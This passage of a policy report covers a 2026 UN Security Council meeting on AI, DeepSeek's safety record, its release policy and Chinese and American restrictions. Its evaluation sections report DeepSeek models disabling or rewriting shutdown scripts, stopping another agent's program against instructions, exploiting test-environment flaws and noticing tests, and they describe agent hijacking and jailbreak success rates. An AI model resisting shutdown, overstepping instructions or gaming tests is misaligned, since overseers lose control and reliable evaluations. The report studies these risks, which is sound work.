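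A presidential statement would have needed every member's consent. France's main request was a global mechanism for governing AI, but Kratsios had ruled out global governance. Diplomats could have agreed on vaguer language that committed members to little, perhaps a sentence about human control, which France, Russia and Pakistan all supported in some form.

A binding measure would be even harder to pass. If France proposed a resolution requiring every country to license its frontier developers, as Bengio wanted, the United States could veto it even if the other fourteen members voted in favor. China could also veto it to protect its own companies, and Russia could do so in the name of national control. The two countries with the leading AI companies can therefore each stop the Council from regulating those companies. Sponsors also tend to weaken or drop a draft before the vote if they expect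 a veto.

The veto does have a small political drawback. Since 2022 the General Assembly has normally held a debate within ten working days of each veto, so a government that blocked a popular AI measure would face criticism from other members. A permanent member that disliked a resolution but wanted to avoid that criticism could abstain and let it pass.

A narrower resolution might have a chance of being adopted. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, relies on each state's own laws and creates no international regulator. A similar resolution could require governments to stop AI developers from helping anyone make biological weapons, which would overlap with the ban Amodei proposed. It would leave the controls at national level, as Lepkin wanted, and the United States might accept it as arms control while rejecting AI governance. The United States co-sponsored Resolution 1540,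 which the Council adopted unanimously.

That precedent also shows that Pakistan might resist. It was an elected member in 2004 too, and although it voted for the final text, it was uneasy about fifteen states making law for all the others. Dar's speech suggests that it would have the same worry about AI. The General Assembly, which created the Scientific Panel, avoids that problem because every country has a vote there and none has a veto. But it can only recommend rules to governments, and the American government has already said that it does not want them.

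## What has DeepSeek done and said about the risks of its models?

Most of DeepSeek's public record on severe risks dates from after the Council meeting. The company published its severe-risk policy on 3 December 2026, ten weeks later, and the most detailed outside tests of its current models came out in October and November. A DeepSeek speaker in September could have explained how the company decides whether to publish a model, but Council members would have had little published material to check the answer against.

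### How capable are the models?

DeepSeek's flagship model when the Council met was V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) lists a preview in April, the finished version on 13 August, and V4.1-Flash, from its leaner Flash line, on 10 September. The newest model listed is V4.1-Flash-1017, a 17 October update to V4.1-Flash. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company promising better benchmark results and "faster task completion".

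DeepSeek releases its model weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice, and it does not forbid any particular use.

The best measurement of how far DeepSeek trails its American rivals is from April, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the V4 Pro preview. CAISI is a government office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

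| Test (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics but did much worse at hacking and on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The questions in those two benchmarks are not public, so developers would have found it hard to train for them. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

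CAISI combined the scores using a method from the design of school exams. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, fitted so that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

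The eight-month figure was probably out of date by September. In July, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reported that the official version of the smaller V4-Flash scored far above the V4 Pro preview on tests of agents. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models in general four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. DeepSeek was probably further behind, since outside testers placed the August V4 Pro below the best open-weight models in every dangerous skill they examined.

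### What had DeepSeek published by September?

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 had almost nothing about dangerous uses. The version published in *Nature* that September, after comments from reviewers, included a safety assessment. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and better with the company's own filters running. It also acknowledged the main problem with open weights, which is that people can retrain a public model and weaken its protections. The acknowledgment came eight months after R1's release and a year before the Council met.

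DeepSeek's staff rarely speak in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should warn society about it. Job loss is a different risk from the loss of control and weapons knowledge that France raised at the Council.

The company's announcements for customers concentrate on performance. The August note on V4 Pro covers agents, settings and prices, and does not mention safety. That alone proves little, because a developer would normally put safety results in a technical report or a model card (the document that accompanies a published model). The July change log lists, among other improvements, a score of 76.7 on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software. DeepSeek presented the score as a sign of "significantly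 enhanced agent capabilities", but the same skills that make an agent more useful to programmers could also help attackers break into computer systems.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares them with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at the Seoul AI summit that May. Some of the wording is identical. Under both, companies promise to red-team their models (have people attack them in search of dangerous weaknesses), to be open about what the models can do, and to make someone inside the company responsible for safety.

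The Chinese text goes further on data security and critical infrastructure, and it mentions precautions for open-source projects. But the Seoul text is mainly about red lines. Companies that sign it agree to say in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came too close to them. DeepSeek signed the Chinese text, which leaves out this commitment, the most demanding one. Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy.

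Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text at the Paris summit in February 2025 and publish safety frameworks like those of Western companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had them by then. DeepSeek published its own framework two years after signing the Chinese commitments. That was slow for a company that released a new model every few months, though it eventually went beyond what it had signed.

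### What did outside testers find?

The harshest results are more than a year old and come from the US agency NIST. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which someone slips malicious instructions to an agent to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, the updated R1 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

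CAISI had a political interest in these results. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on "adversary AI" and American dominance, and CAISI also complained that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Biased presentation is unlikely to explain the difference between 8% and 94%, though. A larger limitation is that the results are old, and DeepSeek has replaced all three models. CAISI's 2026 evaluation measured V4 Pro's capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether these weaknesses remain.

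Two Chinese groups tested newer models in the autumn of 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of agents built on V4.1-Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the group as independent of DeepSeek, which gave it no money, free computing or special access. Developers were using V4.1-Flash-1017 more than any other model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, so its behaviour affected many people.

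Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The researchers explained that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". That is less alarming than a drive to survive, and operators can largely fix it by adding the explicit instruction, but many won't know they need to. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere.

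The fullest assessment is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November by a Chinese research and consulting group that specialises in AI safety. It compared the August V4 Pro with the April preview, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia tested V4 Pro both with and without guardrails, the extra filters that a company runs around a model on its own servers. Its main findings were:

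- **Cyberattacks.** V4 Pro can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology.** It beats human baselines on some tests and may make certain dual-use laboratory work easier to understand.
- **Manipulation.** Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the preview's. It had become much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though less so than the other models.
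- **Loss of control.** It has limited ability to copy or improve itself. Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases, and with them in 12%.

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas Concordia examined (it counted chemistry separately). It resisted deliberate attacks poorly, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attempts to get past its safeguards. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. Concordia said that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy.

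*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek paid for this work. The terms were better than in most customer-supplier arrangements, because the two sides fixed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, several of which were unflattering. The timing was a bigger weakness, since Concordia published its report more than three months after DeepSeek released the model, too late to influence the release.

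Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown tests, so neither the 40% nor Fangcun's 39% reliably estimates how often a DeepSeek agent would resist shutdown in an office. The similarity of the two numbers also means little, because the groups tested different models under different conditions.

Concordia reported that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for a problem's answer or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem in the normal way. This would have interested the Council more than any of the report's percentages. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July, so the finding supports Barrot's view that the incidents were about AI models in general and not just OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could have presented such evidence in September if it had looked for it by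 then.

### Why do open weights change the problem?

DeepSeek cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies of its models. It also cannot suspend the people using them or correct a weakness in every copy, as a company that runs a closed model can do for its customers in a day. The downloads do not include DeepSeek's server-side filters, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Old versions also remain available, so people can still run the version of R1 that answered 94% of malicious requests.

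Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) drew attention to companies that host models themselves, often to keep their data private. These companies have to supply their own guardrails, and Concordia's results suggest that without them, the product is noticeably less safe than the one on DeepSeek's website.

The benefits come from the same features. Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings as well as its answers, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. No developer can alter it without the user's knowledge or block its use in an emergency like Hugging Face's. Outsiders can also fix its faults, which they can't do with a closed model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on which DeepSeek's version repeated official Chinese positions or refused to engage, then published the result. But someone who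 wants help with a weapon can also retrain a model.

Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a release adds to what attackers already have. If a stronger model is available to download, withholding a weaker one achieves very little. That was roughly DeepSeek's position in the autumn of 2026, and it's a good defence of publishing V4 Pro. But some developer always has to be the first to publish a model at a new level of danger, and that developer can't use this defence.

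If open models trail closed ones by about three months, as Raschka measured for Kimi, then a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model with safeguards may be available in an open model without them three months later. Software makers can use the closed model during that time to find and fix flaws. Three months is enough for a well-run technology company, but probably not for a water utility that updates its systems once a year. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can make people resistant to them that quickly.

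Whether open models help attackers or defenders more depends on the danger. They help defenders a lot in cybersecurity, where people use the same skill to find flaws and fix them, but much less against pathogens. A sensible policy would therefore judge each danger separately, as DeepSeek's December policy does.

### DeepSeek's December policy

The policy summary runs to 12 pages and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe three tiers:

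| Tier | Capability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

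DeepSeek approves its online service and the downloadable weights separately, so it could offer a model on its website and keep the weights private. It tests every candidate for open release without the server-side guardrails, a setup much closer to what a downloader will have. It also assesses what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to deceive them.

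This is a serious policy, and it resembles what Bengio asked for in requiring a developer to produce evidence of safety before an irreversible step. But Bengio wanted outsiders to judge that evidence, before training as well as before release. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. The company has promised to keep its safety evaluators organisationally separate from the people who manage releases, which should help, although both groups work for DeepSeek.

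The tiers are also flawed because they measure a model's danger by comparison with other models. If a rival published a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, a DeepSeek model that gave slightly less help would count as L1 and avoid the red-line analysis, even though it might have been L2 the day before. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could justify its release by citing the others', and the most reckless release would raise the permitted level of danger for all of them. The standard evaluation might still catch such a model, but a fixed limit that applied to every tier would be safer.

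Based on Concordia's findings, the August V4 Pro would probably be rated L1 in every area, despite the shutdown results and its weakness under attack. So the new policy might not have delayed the model. The policy's tougher provisions matter only if DeepSeek catches up with Moonshot or the American companies.

Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. It does promise to state in each future model card which risks it assessed and why it published the model. The first of these statements will be more informative than the policy, particularly if DeepSeek admits that it considered holding a model back. 刘 doubted whether AI companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek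 has not yet had to choose between the two in public.

A smaller question is whether Concordia is independent. The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia helped write the standard and was also paid to test a model. Few organisations in China do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but a second tester with no part in the framework would make the results more persuasive.

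### Moonshot's experiment with training data

If DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot had already tried removing a dangerous capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when it took material on cyberattacks out of the training data so that the model would learn less about them. This approach appeals to open-weight developers because, unlike a server-side filter, the protection stays with the model when others download the weights.

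The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Hacking skills may be especially hard to remove this way, because a model can learn much of what they require from ordinary programming. The approach looks more promising for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of retraining, and they lost little general ability. However, they could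 still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and the result may not hold for a model the size of V4 Pro.

Moonshot did not suffer any obvious commercial harm. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights on 4 November. This gave it a chance to notice serious misuse while it could still withhold the weights, although 12 days is a short trial for an irreversible decision.

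Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced skills also limit defenders, because a security team investigating a break-in downloads the same model as a criminal.

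## Why is it hard to bring Chinese AI companies into these talks?

By the end of 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot had test results, release rules and failed experiments that would have been useful for other governments to ask about. The main obstacles are political. The Chinese government restricts what leading AI researchers can do abroad, and American officials and companies accuse the same researchers of stealing American technology.

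### Passports, exit bans and export rules

DeepSeek had only about 130 employees when the first reports of limits on their travel appeared in March 2025, two months after it released R1. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, those who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state gave the order. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were also screening investors before they could meet its managers.

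The state's role was clearer by May 2026. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that people doing "advanced AI work" at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. The rule covered founders, executives and researchers, though outsiders didn't know how senior someone had to be for it to apply. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the surrender of passports was sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little difference in practice.

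Chinese officials reportedly feared that researchers would leak technical secrets, that American companies would buy valuable technology, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. She spent almost three years in Canada fighting extradition.

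Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, eight days before the Council met, China can stop citizens from leaving if they break its rules on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It can also stop people who commit offences abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Researchers have good reason to say very little to foreign officials about a model's weaknesses if they aren't sure whether that counts as exporting technology.

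The authorities have used these powers. In March 2026 they summoned two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta had bought for 2 billion dollars, and questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials then told both men, who lived in Singapore, that they could not leave China. Five days after the Council's meeting, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI executives now also needed permission to leave the country, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

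Liang Wenfeng's absence from international meetings fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it. The Wall Street Journal reported that he turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He rarely speaks in public in China either, so he may simply not have wanted to go.

Control over information probably matters more than travel limits, which cannot explain why a company would refuse to speak by video. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and open-source releases would get a licence automatically. The state would more closely examine companies that transfer the underlying technology or install it on servers abroad.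 By 22 October DeepSeek had registered to release its models openly and license them overseas.

Anyone in New York can download V4 Pro, but an engineer who trained it may need a permit to fly there and explain it. Such a restriction makes some sense from Beijing's point of view, because the engineer knows how to make the next model, whereas people can use the weights to see what this one can do.

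There is much less evidence about what companies are allowed to say. No public document shows Chinese officials editing a company's speech for a foreign audience. But an executive who needs official approval to travel, export and perhaps accept a foreign investor is unlikely to contradict the officials who grant it.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The Chinese government does not deny the risks that France brought to the Council. On 14 September, nine days before the meeting, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a framework that covers most of them. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version, from 2025, had already added the misuse of AI for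 chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes.

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment | Invented answers; poisoned training data; a model that deceives its testers |
| Application | Accidents and misuse when people put AI to work | An agent with too many permissions; a robot that injures someone; automated cyberattacks |
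| Secondary | Wider effects on society, the environment and ethics | Disruption of social structures; AI that escapes human control |

One passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The last example closely matches OpenAI's July accident, though the passage names no company. TC260 also openly acknowledges the weaknesses of open-source models, which Chinese companies specialise in.

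One of the inherent risks on the list is that some countries use export controls to cut others off from chips and software. American negotiators would dislike that item, since many people in Washington see those controls as a way to make AI safer. The two governments could therefore agree on a definition of loss of control and still disagree about whether American chip policy reduces the danger or is part of it.

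The recommended engineering and management measures call for companies to consider safety at every stage from design to withdrawal, keep records that let people trace faults, and prepare for emergencies. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Regulators can also set up sandboxes, where companies test new things under supervision and with limited risk. Measures should be as strict as a system's capabilities, uses and number of users warrant.

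Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that China's AI safety framework is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. That probably gives it more weight than a voluntary pledge, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also decides which chatbots companies can offer to the Chinese public. The television presenter who interviewed Wen said the framework draws red lines for people who download and use open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

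A CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Foreign governments would learn of a failed test only if the Chinese company, tester or regulator involved chose to publish it.

### China's own AI organisation

TC260 names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China first proposed in 2025, as a platform for international work on AI safety. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

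The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian members. No report lists a member of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan. António Guterres attended the signing, although Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as outside the UN system.

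This is somewhat at odds with the Chinese foreign ministry's statement on 15 September, reported by Zhang, that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The ministry would presumably answer that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Western countries also discuss AI in the G7 while supporting talks at the UN, so the contradiction is not unique to China.

WAICO's powers are unclear. The ministry's announcement lists broad aims, such as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect laboratories or require tests. Treaties like this one normally take effect only after enough signatories ratify them, and the announcement doesn't give a date for when this one will. Still, DeepSeek would find it much easier to send someone to Shanghai than to New York. If WAICO becomes the place where Chinese companies discuss safety, they may do so without anyone from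 OpenAI or Anthropic present.

### American restrictions and accusations

Some US federal agencies and several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release. They were mainly worried that the app sent users' data to China. These bans do not apply to private companies.

The limits on chips affect DeepSeek more. American rules block Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's advanced processors, as Quartz noted in June 2026. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters, without offering public evidence, that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to get round the rules through shell companies in South-East Asia.

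DeepSeek has partly answered questions about its chips. In the *Nature* paper on R1, it said it trained the model on 512 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules at the time. It also acknowledged owning some A100s, which it had used for early experiments. The United States stopped sales of the A100 to China in 2022, but companies that had already bought the chips could legally keep them. These disclosures don't cover the models DeepSeek has trained since R1.

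The other accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but disputes arise when a company collects millions of answers from a competitor whose terms forbid it. OpenAI made this complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but that it had trained the base model on web pages that may have contained text written by other AI systems.

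The accusations became much more serious on 8 September 2026, when American law enforcement and intelligence agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had extracted information from American models on a large scale. The agencies added that the Chinese government may have known about it, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that China's progress came from its own efforts and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly.

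Two days after the agencies' statement, Anthropic published a 154-page report. It counted more than 35 million exchanges with its Claude models by DeepSeek and Moonshot combined, according to the Israeli site Ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026). Anthropic said some of these were questions from the two companies' own users, which the companies had passed to Claude without telling the users. A few concerned military sites. Anthropic competes with both companies and its figures come from its own records, so an outside check would be useful.

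The CAC seems to have taken the report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the agency was investigating whether sensitive data had reached Anthropic. Sputnik reported that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says that Alibaba had run a larger campaign but was not the focus of the investigation. This suggests that the regulator cared more about data leaving China than about whether anyone had copied Claude.

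The investigation gives both companies another possible reason for staying away. News of it came out on 22 September, the same day as the report that DeepSeek would brief the Council. If DeepSeek had spoken, it would have appeared alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which 13 days earlier had accused DeepSeek of copying. DeepSeek's own regulator was investigating whether it had leaked secrets to Anthropic.

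### Amodei and the proposal at the G7

Amodei has long argued that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called for stricter limits on chip exports, though he wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

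Amodei took a similar position on 17 June 2026, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. He and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relied on CNBC's unnamed sources. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, cyber operations, bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excluded China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

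China was not invited to the summit. That same day, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, promoted WAICO in Beijing and said any country could join. The American offer also had a credibility problem because five days earlier Washington had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company had disabled them worldwide to comply. Allies considering a coalition could see that they might suddenly lose access.

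Three months later, Amodei asked the Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support. The two positions are compatible. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating missile limits with it. Amodei could argue that China will bargain more seriously if it is behind. But Chinese officials may see a testing regime designed by that coalition as another part of the chip embargo, which would give them little reason to let its inspectors in.

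### The case for including them

Many of the AI models people use, both inside and outside China, are Chinese. DoorDash, an American delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use cheaper Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told her that low cost and the freedom to adapt the models explain most of their appeal. An agreement among American laboratories would not cover the training or testing of these models.

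A limit on one country's developers also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Suppose American companies stopped training new models for six months. If a Chinese company three months behind kept its pace, it would catch up halfway through the pause and lead by the end.

That calculation assumes Chinese companies can keep their pace without American models. If Anthropic and the American agencies are right about distillation, part of the Chinese companies' progress comes from those models and would slow when the models stopped improving. People who believe the accusations therefore have somewhat less reason to worry about being overtaken during a pause. Copying probably doesn't explain all of the progress, though, because Chinese laboratories have published training methods that American developers later used.

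### The case for caution

A Chinese executive might say only what officials had approved. American executives also protect their interests, but Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown in the same week that Trump rejected one. It's hard to imagine Liang contradicting Xi Jinping in public. So a DeepSeek speech would be poor evidence of what the company's researchers believe. It could still be useful as a commitment, particularly if officials had approved it, because the government would then find it harder to disown.

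Technical talks could also spread dangerous knowledge. A tester explaining how someone tricked a model into helping with a pathogen may have to describe the trick. Governments also worry about losing commercial and military secrets. Participants can reduce the risk by sharing results and keeping methods private, but then others have to take more on trust.

Verification is weak in China, where the framework is non-binding. It is not much better in the United States, where the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. Gioino reported that officials had not said what was in it or when companies would start using it. Weak verification is a reason not to rely on promises from either country's companies, so it doesn't justify excluding only the Chinese ones.

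### What happened when Chinese participants came

Chinese scientists have discussed these dangers with Western scientists for years. In 2023 Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), participants signed a statement urging countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with limited skills might have some of the hacking methods that states have.

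The London meeting supports the case for inclusion fairly well. The signatories agreed on a specific warning that included a date, five months before France raised much the same dangers at the Council. State influence did not prevent the agreement, and a general warning does not disclose technical methods. But the best-known Chinese signatories were professors, who have no product to defend and apparently could still travel. Their statement also did not commit any company to anything, so there was nothing to verify.

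At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, including a promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit the following February. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did the French company Mistral. In January 2025, the United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, saying that it helped China's military. The two events were probably unrelated, but other Chinese companies could see that joining a Western safety agreement had not protected Zhipu.

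The Seoul summit shows that a Chinese developer will sign the same text as its American rivals, and that signing achieves little if nobody checks whether developers keep their commitments. Open-weight models make some of that checking easier. CAISI tested V4 Pro without needing DeepSeek's permission, whereas a Chinese laboratory would need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased American model. Outsiders could start by running the same tests on every published Chinese model and asking its developer to respond to the results. A DeepSeek engineer could respond from Hangzhou without travelling to a meeting.

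## What followed the meeting?

The United States and China made the most concrete agreement on AI that autumn, and they had settled its main point before the Security Council met. The Center on International Cooperation described three kinds of effort under way: coalitions of countries with similar views, a limited US–China agreement on AI incidents, and UN talks open to every country, which might in time bring the other two together. All the briefers had supported some form of telling others when an AI system causes trouble, and both the coalitions and the US–China deal took up that idea.

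### A hotline agreed before the Council met

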